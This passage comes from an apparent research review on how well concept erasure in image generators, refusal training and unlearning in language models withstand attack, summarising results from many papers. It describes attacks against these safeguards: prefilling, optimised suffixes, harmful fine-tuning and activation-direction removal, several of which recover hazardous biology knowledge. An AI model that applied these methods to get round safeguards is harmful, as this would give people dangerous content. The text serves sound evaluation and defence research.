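One number cannot describe the gap between ordinary and optimised prompts. For Van Gogh, the prefix raises the top-1 success rate by 30 percentage points for ESD and 32 for UCE. ESD's rate rises sixteenfold, while UCE's rises by half because UCE had hardly removed the style to begin with. An average-case test is therefore enough to reject the UCE model, but it would have suggested that the ESD model had almost completely removed the style.

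Much of the effect does not depend on optimisation. When Zhang and colleagues gave the ESD nudity model 40 random prefixes, without gradient guidance, the success rate reached 58%. An attacker could therefore achieve about two-thirds of the rise from 20% to 76% by repeatedly trying random tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar when they gave a chatbot 50 tries at each plain request. The ESD model's erasure was so closely tied to the original wording that meaningless text in front of the request often undid it.

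Changing the noise did not have this effect. Across 40 noise patterns per request, the average success rate was 14%. We cannot tell from this average how many requests would have succeeded at least once.

### Does adversarial training close the gap?

Receler appears to have no gap between ordinary and optimised prompts in *M-ErasureBench*, by Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025). They erased each of ten everyday objects and animals from Stable Diffusion, made 150 pictures per concept from simple prompts that named it, and then repeated the test with prompts from an attack called Ring-A-Bell. The table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found the erased concept. For the last two columns, they replaced the typed text with an embedding learned from pictures of the concept, using the original model in one column and the erased model in the other.

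| Method | Simple prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts | Embedding from original model | Embedding from erased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% | 41.2% | 91.1% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% | 90.4% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% | 12.4% | 56.0% |

Ring-A-Bell does not use the erased model. It uses the text encoder to find how prompts with the concept differ from prompts without it, then searches for tokens that produce the same difference. Receler's 14.8% is therefore a result against a fixed attack that was not tailored to it. When Weng and colleagues optimised the embedding on Receler itself, the concept came back in 56.0% of pictures. Receler therefore does show a gap between ordinary and optimised prompts when the attack targets it directly, although it still does much better than ESD and UCE.

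An embedding is a list of numbers that a user cannot type into an ordinary prompt box, so the 56.0% describes an attacker with deeper access. The benchmark did not include typed prompts optimised on Receler, and their success rate could be much lower. Weng and colleagues also started the generator from noise computed from a picture of the object. This brought the concept back more than 90% of the time for all three methods, but such noise already contains information about the object.

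The concepts behind the 14.8% average also differed widely. For cars, Receler's rate rose from 51% with simple prompts to 79% with Ring-A-Bell, while for several other concepts it fell to zero. For dogs, Receler's rate was only 2% with simple prompts, but embeddings learned on Receler succeeded 92% of the time.

*R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) provides a more direct test with typed prompts. Its method, RACE, adds a small adversarial change to the concept's embedding at each step of ESD's training, so that the model also learns to suppress nearby embeddings. Kim, Min and Yang ran UnlearnDiffAtk on ESD models trained with and without RACE.

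| Erased concept | ESD, plain | ESD, attacked | RACE, plain | RACE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh style | 4% | 36% | 0% | 4% |
| Nudity | 14% | 80% | 5% | 47% |
| Church | 16% | 68% | 2% | 38% |
| Illegal acts | 29% | 85% | 20% | 80% |

Adversarial training nearly closed the gap for Van Gogh's style, reduced it for nudity and churches, and did little to reduce it for illegal acts, which cover many different scenes. It also made the generator worse at depicting other objects. After Kim and colleagues erased parachutes, a classifier recognised the other test objects in 41% of RACE's pictures, compared with 57% of ESD's.

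The results also show that optimised prompts can be less effective than plain requests when the search doesn't use the model under test. PEZ, an attack that works without access to the erased model, recovered nudity from ESD 8% of the time, compared with 14% for plain requests.

### Longer prompts and more directions

Later attacks searched larger spaces. *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Beerens, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents RECORD, an attack that writes a whole prompt of up to 64 tokens. It starts with random tokens and revises one position at a time, making 20 passes through the prompt. At each position, it uses gradients to shortlist 64 replacements, tests them, and keeps the best one only if it brings the erased model's noise predictions closer to those the original model makes when asked for the concept.

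The success rate here is the share of 500 pictures, ten from each of 50 prompts, that show the concept, so it is close to the average elicitation probability of the prompts the search found. Zhang and colleagues instead scored each prefix on the noise pattern they had optimised it for. This difference affects the success rate considerably. When Beerens and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk, it recovered the Van Gogh style from ESD in only 5.4% of pictures, though this was partly because they used a different classifier and made the attack fill 64 tokens.

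By varying the length of the prompt, they showed how success depends on the space the attacker may search:

| Erased model | Plain request | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, Van Gogh | 3.4% | 26.2% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| UCE, Van Gogh | 52.8% | 94.2% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| AdvUnlearn, Van Gogh | 0.8% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 33.0% |
| AdvUnlearn, garbage truck | 0.2% | 63.8% | 59.6% | 50.0% |

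Testing ESD with only 16-token prompts would have found less than half the failure rate found with 64 tokens. UCE's failure rate was already near its maximum at 16. The garbage truck failure rate falls as the prompt grows, probably because the search gets harder, since extra tokens should rarely make the best available prompt worse. The 50.0% in the last column understates the worst case because a shorter prompt produced a higher rate.

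RECORD also exposed a weakness in AdvUnlearn that earlier attacks had missed. The attack success rate against AdvUnlearn for Van Gogh's style was 2.8% under two earlier attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, but 33.0% under RECORD. RACE's 4% for the same style could rise similarly under a stronger attack.

Against one erasure method, Scissorhands, RECORD succeeded only 1.0% of the time on garbage trucks. But Scissorhands degrades image quality more than the other methods do, and a generator that produces poor images will produce few recognisable trucks whatever the prompt.

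SubAttack, first posted in 2025 and described by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens*, learns new embeddings from 100 pictures of the concept. Each is a weighted sum of existing token embeddings, with no negative weights. Each new embedding must be at right angles to those before it, so the search has to look for different ways back to the concept. The standard attack learns five such embeddings and succeeds if any of them works.

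Chen and colleagues measured how often attempts to generate nudity in ESD succeeded as they added directions, averaging over 18 runs on the same 60 combinations of prompt and noise. Plain requests succeeded 15.0% of the time. One direction raised that to 61.7%, five to 78.0%, ten to 81.9% and thirty to 88.7%. The first direction added 47 percentage points and the next 29 added 27 in total, so a few directions are enough to find most of the failures here.

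SubAttack can also reuse its results. It takes about eight minutes to learn a direction, which then works on prompts and noise patterns that were not used in the search. UnlearnDiffAtk has to run a new search for each one. Over 900 combinations of prompt and noise, SubAttack took an average of 54 seconds per combination, including the time to generate the pictures, while UnlearnDiffAtk took about 15 minutes. The time an attacker spends per picture therefore depends heavily on how many pictures they want.

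Against RECE, plain requests for a church succeeded 3.3% of the time, while SubAttack succeeded 80.3% of the time. SubAttack's success rate was only slightly higher, at 82.7%, against UCE, which lacks RECE's extra protection.

### Why the choice of attack can reorder the methods

Chen and colleagues ran several attacks on the same erased models. For churches, the ranking depends on which column of results a developer reads. SPM is another method that changes the U-Net.

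| Method | Plain request | UnlearnDiffAtk | SubAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 6.6% | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| ESD | 9.3% | 51.7% | 91.3% |
| SPM | 43.8% | 53.7% | 84.9% |
| FMN | 51.6% | 35.3% | 97.8% |

FMN is the worst method under plain requests, the best under UnlearnDiffAtk and the worst again under SubAttack. UCE's ranking moves in the opposite direction. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds less often against FMN than a plain request does, so FMN's good result there reflects a failed attack. An attacker can always send the plain request, so FMN's worst-case rate is at least 51.6%, level with ESD's rate under UnlearnDiffAtk.

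Other reversals have no such simple explanation. In Beerens and colleagues' tests on garbage trucks, AdvUnlearn looked safer than ESD under plain requests (0.2% against 6.2%) but less safe under RECORD (50.0% against 38.8%).

Reversals happen because there are many routes from a prompt to a picture, and each erasure method blocks only some of them. UCE changes how particular phrases enter the U-Net, so an attacker can look for other phrases. AdvUnlearn changes only the text encoder. Typed prompts must pass through that encoder, but an attacker who can give the U-Net a finished representation of a prompt bypasses the defence completely. Beerens and colleagues recovered nudity from AdvUnlearn in 39.2% of pictures with typed prompts and in up to 98.6% with such representations.

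A defence can also block some attacks much better than others, so the measured failure rate depends on the search used. Chen and colleagues learned 100 SubAttack directions for nudity in ESD and removed them from the embedding of every token. Plain requests then never succeeded, and UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 51.1% to 4.6%. But SubAttack still succeeded 42.3% of the time after learning new directions on the protected model, and an attack that could use any embedding succeeded 75.7% of the time.

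## Testing whether an erased concept is gone from the image model

An attack that gets a generator to produce churches after "church" has been erased proves that some input still produces a church. The model may have kept everything it learned about churches and lost only the connection to the word, in which case methods nobody has tested yet can also recover that knowledge. Or the attacker's input may have carried enough information about churches to get one from a model that knew nothing about them. In that case, the attacker could have done the same with any generator, and the erasure may have worked.

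### Steering away from a concept and destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways an erasure method can work. Guidance-based avoidance changes how the prompt steers the picture. A model asked for a church draws something else, but it could still draw a church if something steered it there. Destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to draw a church under any input. The prompt still steers it towards churches, but it draws the nearest thing it can.

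Ordinary outputs do not show whether the model has lost the concept or only avoids drawing it. An image model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters, so a model that draws a landscape when prompted for a church could be doing so for either reason.

Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. Four were UCE, RECE and two versions of ESD. ESD-u changes the U-Net's weights generally, while ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. Of the other three, gradient ascent trains the model to increase its error on pictures of the concept. Task Vector trains a copy to draw the concept more readily, then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

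As the erasure got stronger, models erased with gradient ascent or Task Vector tended to settle on one replacement for the concept, while those erased with the two ESD versions produced a variety of images. This fits the distinction, since a model with intact guidance should keep producing similar images. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can produce a consistent replacement too, so they also used several probes designed to bring the concept back.

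### Learned words, partial pictures and added noise

One kind of probe searches for an input that makes the erased model generate the concept. Lu and colleagues used two such probes, UnlearnDiffAtk and textual inversion. Both keep the model's weights fixed and look for the input with which the model best predicts the noise added to an example picture of the concept. UnlearnDiffAtk has to end on real tokens that a user could type. Textual inversion learns a new word whose embedding can take any value, so it has a much larger space to search.

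Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, were the first to use textual inversion to test erasure. They learned embeddings for ten everyday objects from 30 pictures each and tried them on seven erasure methods. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9% of pictures when the prompt named it and in 57.9% when the prompt used the learned embedding, compared with 77.9% for the unmodified model. For ESD, one of the seven methods, the rate rose from 0.2% to 60.1%. Pham and colleagues concluded that the methods act like filters on the input and leave the concept in the model.

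Lu and colleagues also used probes that give the model part of a picture. In inpainting, they blanked out a square in the middle of a picture of the concept and asked the erased model to fill it in. In diffusion completion, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model ran the rest.

Lu and colleagues' last method for bringing the concept back was to add extra random noise after every denoising step. If the erasure only steered the model's usual denoising path away from the concept, the added noise may move it back. They made 24 pictures per prompt at different noise settings and kept the one that best matched the concept's name according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text.

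The table shows the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows the same measure for concepts that were not erased, where higher is better.

| Method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 26.8% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
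| ESD-x | 3.6% | 21.0% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 7.2% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 16.6% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 10.3% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful on plain prompts, and the differences between them are too small to guide a choice. Testing with only one attack can also be misleading. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, RECE looks almost as thorough as STEREO, but textual inversion brings the concept back in 58.2% of pictures, not far below the rate for UCE. RECE's extra protection evidently covers little beyond the inputs that a search over real tokens can reach.

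STEREO resists both learned and typed inputs, but it drew the erased concept in 21.2% of pictures when the original model ran the first ten steps. When the original model ran the first five, the figure was only 3.2%.

Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the concept. Textual inversion recovered it only 0.6% of the time, no better than a plain prompt. But UnlearnDiffAtk reached 6.5%, so a low score under textual inversion does not rule out a higher one under another search. Gradient ascent also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which a classifier recognised in 52.2% of its pictures, compared with 75.0% for UCE. A model that draws badly will fail some probes for that reason alone, as Scissorhands did with garbage trucks, but a loss of about a third in general drawing ability cannot explain a fall from 71.2% to 0.6%.

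Each added-noise result is the best of 24 pictures, so some of the increase over a plain prompt comes from extra tries. A standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step brought the concept back in 16.9% of pictures for UCE and 13.0% for ESD-u, so much of the effect occurs without a special noise level.

### Recovered or supplied?

Textual inversion was designed to add concepts to an image generator. From a few photos of a particular toy, it learns an embedding that lets the generator draw that toy in new scenes, even though the toy may never have appeared in the training data. If the method works for an unknown toy, its success with churches is weak evidence that an erased model retains the concept of a church.

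Inpainting has the same weakness in a more obvious form. The blanked square was 225 by 225 pixels in a 512 by 512 picture, so about 81% of the picture was left untouched, and the classifier judged the whole picture. The original model scored 77.7%, UCE 69.1% and gradient ascent 61.7%. Gradient ascent's score is a hundred times its score under textual inversion, and the simplest explanation is that most of the church was already in the picture. Lu and colleagues also computed CLIP scores for the filled square alone, which is a fairer measure. A lower score means a poorer match with the concept. The original model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. ESD-u, which Lu and colleagues class as avoidance, therefore looks slightly more thorough here than gradient ascent, their clearest case of destruction.

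To tell whether a probe recovers a concept still in the model or supplies it from outside, a tester needs a comparison model that never learned the concept. This model should have the same architecture and be trained in the same way on the same data, with the concept's pictures removed. The probe's score on it gives a floor, and its score on the original model before erasure gives a ceiling. ESD-u's 31.8% under textual inversion would mean little if the comparison model scored 30%, but if it scored 2%, most of the 31.8% would come from knowledge left over from the original training. The comparison model is expensive to make because it requires the complete retraining that concept erasure is meant to avoid.

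Gradient ascent's low scores show that textual inversion can't force a concept onto every model, and that ten steps run by the original model are not enough by themselves to produce a recognisable object. But they can't fully replace this control. Gradient ascent trains a model to make errors on pictures of the concept, which could make it worse at drawing them than a model that was never trained on any. Its 0.6% may therefore be lower than the control's score would be.

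Pham and colleagues ran a small version of the proper control. They trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one with every digit and one without the zeros. Textual inversion produced worse zeros from the model trained without them. They also tried textual inversion on the unmodified Stable Diffusion with four film characters. Their search of LAION-5B, a very large public collection of captioned pictures, found Sonic and Miles Morales many times, Gwen Stacy only a few times, and Spiderman 2099 not at all. Textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099.

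These tests are evidence of residual knowledge, but they don't measure how much remains. Pham and colleagues show sample pictures and report no success rates, so there is no baseline to subtract from ESD's 60.1%. A digit is also far simpler than a church, and a search that does worse may still sometimes succeed.

Pham and colleagues also found that an embedding learned on an erased model makes the original model draw the erased style. They take this to suggest that erasure left the concept in the model and changed only which inputs produce it. That inference is not very secure, because the two models are still largely the same, so an embedding that built Van Gogh's brushwork from more basic features might work in both.

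### Working backwards from a picture

Another group of probes searches over the starting noise instead of the prompt. In a process called inversion, a tester runs image generation backwards from a picture to find noise that would produce it. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) applied inversion to nine erasure methods and six concepts. For every method, they found noise from which the model reproduced pictures of the erased concept with high fidelity.

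Noise that would never be drawn at random is weak evidence that the model remembers the concept, so they also measured how typical the noise was. They compared the noise behind pictures of the erased concept with the noise behind ordinary photos from COCO, a standard dataset. Their measure is a ratio of distances from random noise, and a value of 1 means the two sets of noise are equally typical. Higher values indicate more thorough erasure, and the highest was 2.49, for the ESD method on parachutes. Many methods scored about the same as the unmodified model.

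Rusanovsky and colleagues used the unmodified model and the COCO photos as controls, but not a model that had never learned the concept. They also define memory as the ability to generate the concept, whether from particular training pictures or from general skill, so a model that had never seen a church but could generate one from general skill would count as remembering churches. This definition is reasonable for a developer worried about outputs, but we can't use it to determine what erasure removed.

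In one test, Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a church picture into patches, shuffled them, inverted the result on a model with churches erased, regenerated it from the resulting noise and put the patches back in order. The CLIP similarity to "church" was only 10% lower than for the original picture, although a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001. No model learns shuffled churches from its training data, so the noise must have carried much of the picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues argue that their two measures still detect the difference, because the shuffled picture needed less typical noise and came out with much lower fidelity.

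Inversion can often seem to recover a concept that the network never learned. As a control, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, ran ordinary inversion on a network with random weights. It "recovered" Van Gogh's style in 48% of attempts and Taylor Swift's face in 86%. The group's earlier, more accurate form of inversion was an even worse test of knowledge, with rates of 60% and 88%.

They traced the fault to the path between picture and noise. When a diffusion model's noising process works properly, the expected squared size of the noisy picture at step t is

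ᾱ_t ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱ_t) D

where z₀ is the clean picture in the model's internal format, D is the number of values in it, and ᾱ_t is a factor that falls towards zero as noise replaces the picture. On the random network, the size collapsed far below this. The end point was presumably not real noise, and still held the picture in a disguised form. TINA+ penalises paths that fall far below the expected size. With the penalty, the random network's success rate fell to 0% for both targets.

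Xiang and colleagues then ran the corrected probe on erased models with an empty prompt. Models erased with STEREO produced nudity in 97.5% of attempts under this probe, compared with 25.4% under UnlearnDiffAtk. The corresponding figures were 46% and 0% for Van Gogh's style, and 94% and 0% for Taylor Swift's face. The probe's average rate for nudity across eight erasure methods was 91.7%.

This is better evidence of residual knowledge than the earlier inversions, because the probe fails on a network with random weights. But a random network is a very lenient control, since it has not learned to represent edges, faces or human bodies. A generator trained on millions of faces, none of them Taylor Swift's, might redraw her from suitable noise because it has learned to draw faces in general. Xiang and colleagues also designed the penalty after seeing the random network's false recoveries, so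 its 0% recovery rate confirms that the correction works but is weaker evidence about other models. The false-recovery rate for a well-trained model that never saw the concept is still unmeasured.

Evidence from ordinary random noise avoids this objection because nobody has put a picture into the noise. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that erased concepts reappear under naturally sampled starting noise, without optimisation, so a prompt can pass one test and fail when a user runs it again. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) finds the same dependence on noise after erasure with ESD and Receler, and warns that a test with fixed noise can miss failures. If random noise and a plain prompt can produce an erased concept, such as a church, it must have come from the model.

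### Measuring how far the model is from the concept

The reappearances under random noise suggest a different way to measure depth, which is to ask how probable the concept still is when the erased model runs normally. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, proposes a "barrier" for this:

B(E) = −log P(E)

E is the event that the finished picture shows the concept, and P(E) is its probability under the erased model's own sampling. The barrier is −ln P(E), so it is 6.9 for a concept that appears in one picture in a thousand and 13.8 for one that appears in one in a million.

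Random sampling is slow when P(E) is small, so Zhu turns the problem into one of steering, with a small push u added to the noise at every denoising step. The penalty for a whole path is half the squared size of the pushes, added up over time. A mathematical result from 1998 shows that the lowest average penalty for guaranteeing that the concept appears is −log P(E).

This is because the pushing is measured by how much it changes the probabilities of the model's possible paths. The least pushing that guarantees a church keeps only the paths on which the model would have drawn one anyway, in their original proportions. This makes each of those paths 1/P(E) times as likely as before, and the logarithm of that factor is −log P(E). If churches are still common, the model needs hardly any pushing.

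The exact minimum is out of reach for a real generator. Zhu's practical estimate, called ΔS, uses one push per step and adjusts them all by gradient descent to minimise

½ Σ ‖u_t‖² Δt + λ · max(0, τ − h(x))

Here h(x) is a detector's score for the finished picture x, τ is the threshold that score must reach, Δt is the length of a step, and λ sets the penalty for falling short. The search could find pictures that fool the detector, so the main version of the estimate counts the concept as present only when two different image models both detect it.

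To check the barrier, Zhu made 1,500 pictures with each erased model, using ordinary prompts that named the concept, and counted how many showed it. The barrier estimate did not use the detectors that made this count. Across 18 combinations of concept and erasure method, covering objects and nudity, the rank correlation between barrier and this leakage was −0.76, so models with higher barriers tended to leak less. In all 18 comparisons of two methods on the same concept, the method with the higher barrier leaked less.

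That perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because 11 of the 18 comparisons involved SLD, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and has a barrier close to zero. The barrier was also right in the other seven comparisons.

The nudity results cover explicit prompts, which ask directly for a nude picture, and 931 prompts from I2P. I2P is a public benchmark whose prompts often produce nudity without asking for it outright.

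| Model | Barrier estimate | Leakage, I2P prompts | Leakage, explicit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 0 | 19.7% | 88.2% |
| SLD | about 0 | 14.1% | 85.5% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 9.9% | 16.4% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 1.9% | 9.8% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

A developer who tested SLD only on I2P would report a leakage rate of 14.1%, a sixth of the rate on explicit prompts. Neither figure involves an attacker. Zhu attributes the difference to SLD's shallowness, arguing that its guidance suits prompts like those in I2P and fails elsewhere. Most of the difference probably comes from the prompts themselves, since the unmodified model's rate (first row of the table) also rises, from 19.7% on I2P to 88.2% on explicit prompts. Relative to that model, SLD cut leakage by 28% on I2P and by 3% on explicit prompts, so its weakness depends partly on the prompts, but it removed little in either case.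 Zhu describes the weight-editing methods as stable across the two sets, which is true of RECE but not of ESD, whose rate rises fivefold.

### How much weight the barrier can bear

Zhu claims only that the barrier ranks models, and the nudity table shows why it can't do more. RECE produced nudity in 1.4% of pictures, which corresponds to a true barrier of about 4.3, but the estimate was 224.5. A barrier that high would make nudity too rare for anyone ever to observe, yet Zhu observed it about 21 times in 1,500 pictures. The search finds one set of pushes that works, not necessarily the smallest, so a low estimate proves that the concept is easy to reach, but a high one may just mean that the search did poorly.

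The estimates also shrink when the search runs for longer. Going from 60 to 150 rounds of optimisation lowered the estimate from 240 to 146 for churches under RECE, from 249 to 122 for garbage trucks under RECE, and from 250 to 143 for parachutes under UCE. Restarting the search with different random numbers typically moved an estimate by 8 to 38. Zhu reports that the order of the models stays the same with a larger budget, but the order of these three estimates changed, with churches under RECE lowest at 60 rounds and highest at 150. These differences are within the variation between restarts and are between different concepts, so they do not overturn the comparisons within each concept, but they do mean that a small difference between two barriers is not very informative.

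Zhu measured how far each method had moved the cross-attention weights from their original values and used that distance to predict which of two models would leak more on a concept left out of the fitting. This much simpler measure was right 18 times out of 19, compared with 18 out of 18 for the barrier, so the barrier has no clear advantage as a predictor of leakage. But the barrier can be computed from the erased model alone, whereas the distance requires the original weights and is zero by definition for SLD.

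A developer also doesn't need a predictor for leakage that is easy to count, because making and checking 1,500 pictures takes a few minutes on one graphics card, about as long as estimating a barrier. The barrier would be most useful where counting finds nothing, as with golf balls under RECE, which never appeared in 1,500 pictures. By the rule of three, the leakage rate there could still be as high as 0.2%. Zhu used optimised pushes to estimate a probability of about three in a billion, but on a toy diffusion process in two dimensions. For a full image generator, estimates of rates too low to measure by sampling can't be checked by counting pictures.

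The paths that the search finds help show where a concept survives. Zhu used them, together with pictures that had leaked during sampling, to edit the models again. Nudity under UCE fell from 16.2% of pictures to none in 1,500 new ones, while the same kind of edit in random directions left 1.4%. For churches under RECE, leakage fell from 7.1% to 2.1%, while random directions raised it to 8.8%. These rates come from ordinary prompts, so they do not show whether the repaired models would withstand an optimised prompt.

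The same limit applies to the barrier itself. It measures how likely the concept is for a given prompt and random noise, so it is an average-case quantity, even though estimating it requires a search. An attacker can change the prompt. Across 31 erased models, Zhu found a rank correlation of magnitude 0.74 between barriers and resistance to text attacks, but some models that scored well on the barrier still produced the concept under attack. RECE's barrier for objects averaged 2.6 times UCE's in Zhu's comparison, yet Lu and colleagues recovered the erased objects from RECE in more than half of their images by learning a new word.

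## Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering in language models, compared by depth

Developers have three main ways to keep a language model from giving users hazardous knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests but leaves its knowledge in place. Unlearning alters a finished model so that it loses a chosen body of knowledge. Data filtering removes the relevant text from the training data, so the model never learns it. Tests of image generators with erased concepts often could not show whether a probe had recovered a concept or supplied it, because nobody had trained a full-size generator without the concept for comparison. This question is easier to answer for language models, because several research groups have trained them without a chosen subject.

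### Refusal in the first few tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each in the light of the request and the tokens already written. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is therefore a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by making the first token h₁ very unlikely, even if the model would readily continue the harmful answer after h₁. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls this "shallow safety alignment" and shows it in two widely used chat models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B.

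They took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to them. They then gave each answer, token by token, to a chat model and to the base model from which its developer had made it. At each position k they computed

D_KL( π_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chat model and the base model, which measures how much their probabilities for the next token differ, was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have.

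As this predicts, changing only the opening of an answer changed how often the model answered harmfully. The Llama 2 base model, which has no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. The chat model almost never gave a harmful answer to a plain request. When they started its answers with five tokens of a harmful answer (prefilling), the attack success rate was 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it was 57.0%.

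Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the training examples. People who write example answers for training do not begin one harmfully and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. Shallowness also helps explain why fine-tuning (further training) undoes refusal so quickly. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate against the Llama chat model from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's probabilities changed most at the first few tokens.

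As a remedy, they trained the chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The refusal came at once in half of the training cases and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in the rest. The divergence from the base model then stayed high much further into the answer.

| Attack | Original chat model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
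| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling at varied randomness settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The remedy helped most against prefilling, which closely resembles the new training examples. A gradient search for a suffix to add to the request still succeeded almost one time in five.

A second remedy penalises fine-tuning that shifts the probabilities of the first five tokens. It cut the attack success rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. This could protect a model that customers fine-tune through the developer's service, but not one with public weights, because an attacker can leave out the penalty.

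### Later tests of deeper refusal

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used much longer prefills to test a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with Qi and colleagues' deepening method. On four sets of harmful requests, after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, this model refused in 47% to 61% of cases, while the ordinary Gemma refused in at most 1.3%. The method as first published cut off its harmful examples within 100 tokens, which may be why the protection weakens later in an answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method only moves the failure point deeper. Their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Zhang and colleagues looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, while Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether the output was harmful.

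Zhang and colleagues also found that models can register that an answer is harmful without stopping. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a prefill of 100 tokens. When the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of the answer, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. In open models, a simple classifier that read the internal activations at that marker detected nearly all the harmful answers. Refusal training had evidently left a usable signal deep into the answer, but the models rarely acted on it during ordinary generation.

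Other results also suggest that deepening the refusal is worthwhile but insufficient. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a similar token-by-token measure to a staged form of preference training. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression of harmful text rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models, and the models resisted prefilling better. But *JULI* (2025) reports that an attacker with the weights raised the deepened Llama 2's harm score on AdvBench from 1.01 for plain requests to 4.72.

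### How much unlearning hides

The usual test of whether a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge is WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions on dangerous biology. The unlearning method RMU trains a model to scramble its internal activations when a text touches on the hazardous subject and to leave them unchanged otherwise. Human testers have already recovered answers from RMU-trained models through conversation.

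*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei et al., 2024) examines whether unlearning goes deeper than refusal training. It compares three versions of Zephyr 7B, a small open model. Two had undergone unlearning, one with RMU and the other with NPO, and the third had been trained to refuse questions on the same subjects with DPO, a common form of preference training. To keep refusals from affecting the scores, the researchers took whichever of the four option letters the model rated most probable as its answer. The unmodified model scored 64.4%.

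| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Answers read from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Selected weights deleted | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| One direction per layer removed from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 permitted texts | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

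On plain questions the three methods look equally thorough. RMU looks the deepest when Łucki and colleagues read answers from the intermediate layers, because its score is barely higher than on plain questions. But each of the other four attacks recovered more knowledge from RMU than from the other two methods. The ten fine-tuning texts in the last row came from material the model was supposed to keep, such as general biology, so they could hardly have taught it the answers to hundreds of questions on dangerous biology. Fine-tuning on them also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by less than two percentage points.

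Researchers had earlier reported that RMU withstood the standard gradient search for adversarial text. Łucki and colleagues adapted that search to RMU's mechanism, looking for a prefix that keeps the model from detecting that the subject is hazardous. A single prefix optimised on six questions raised the score on the whole benchmark to 53.9%. RMU's earlier apparent robustness, like that of the defences that had passed fixed attacks, was due more to the attack used than to the model.

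A model can regain accuracy on WMDP-Bio without regaining knowledge of biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. A model that had lost the subject but recovered its skill at multiple-choice tests could therefore score in the mid-40s, which is about what NPO scored with the optimised prefix. RMU's 61.6% is too high for test-taking skill alone to explain.

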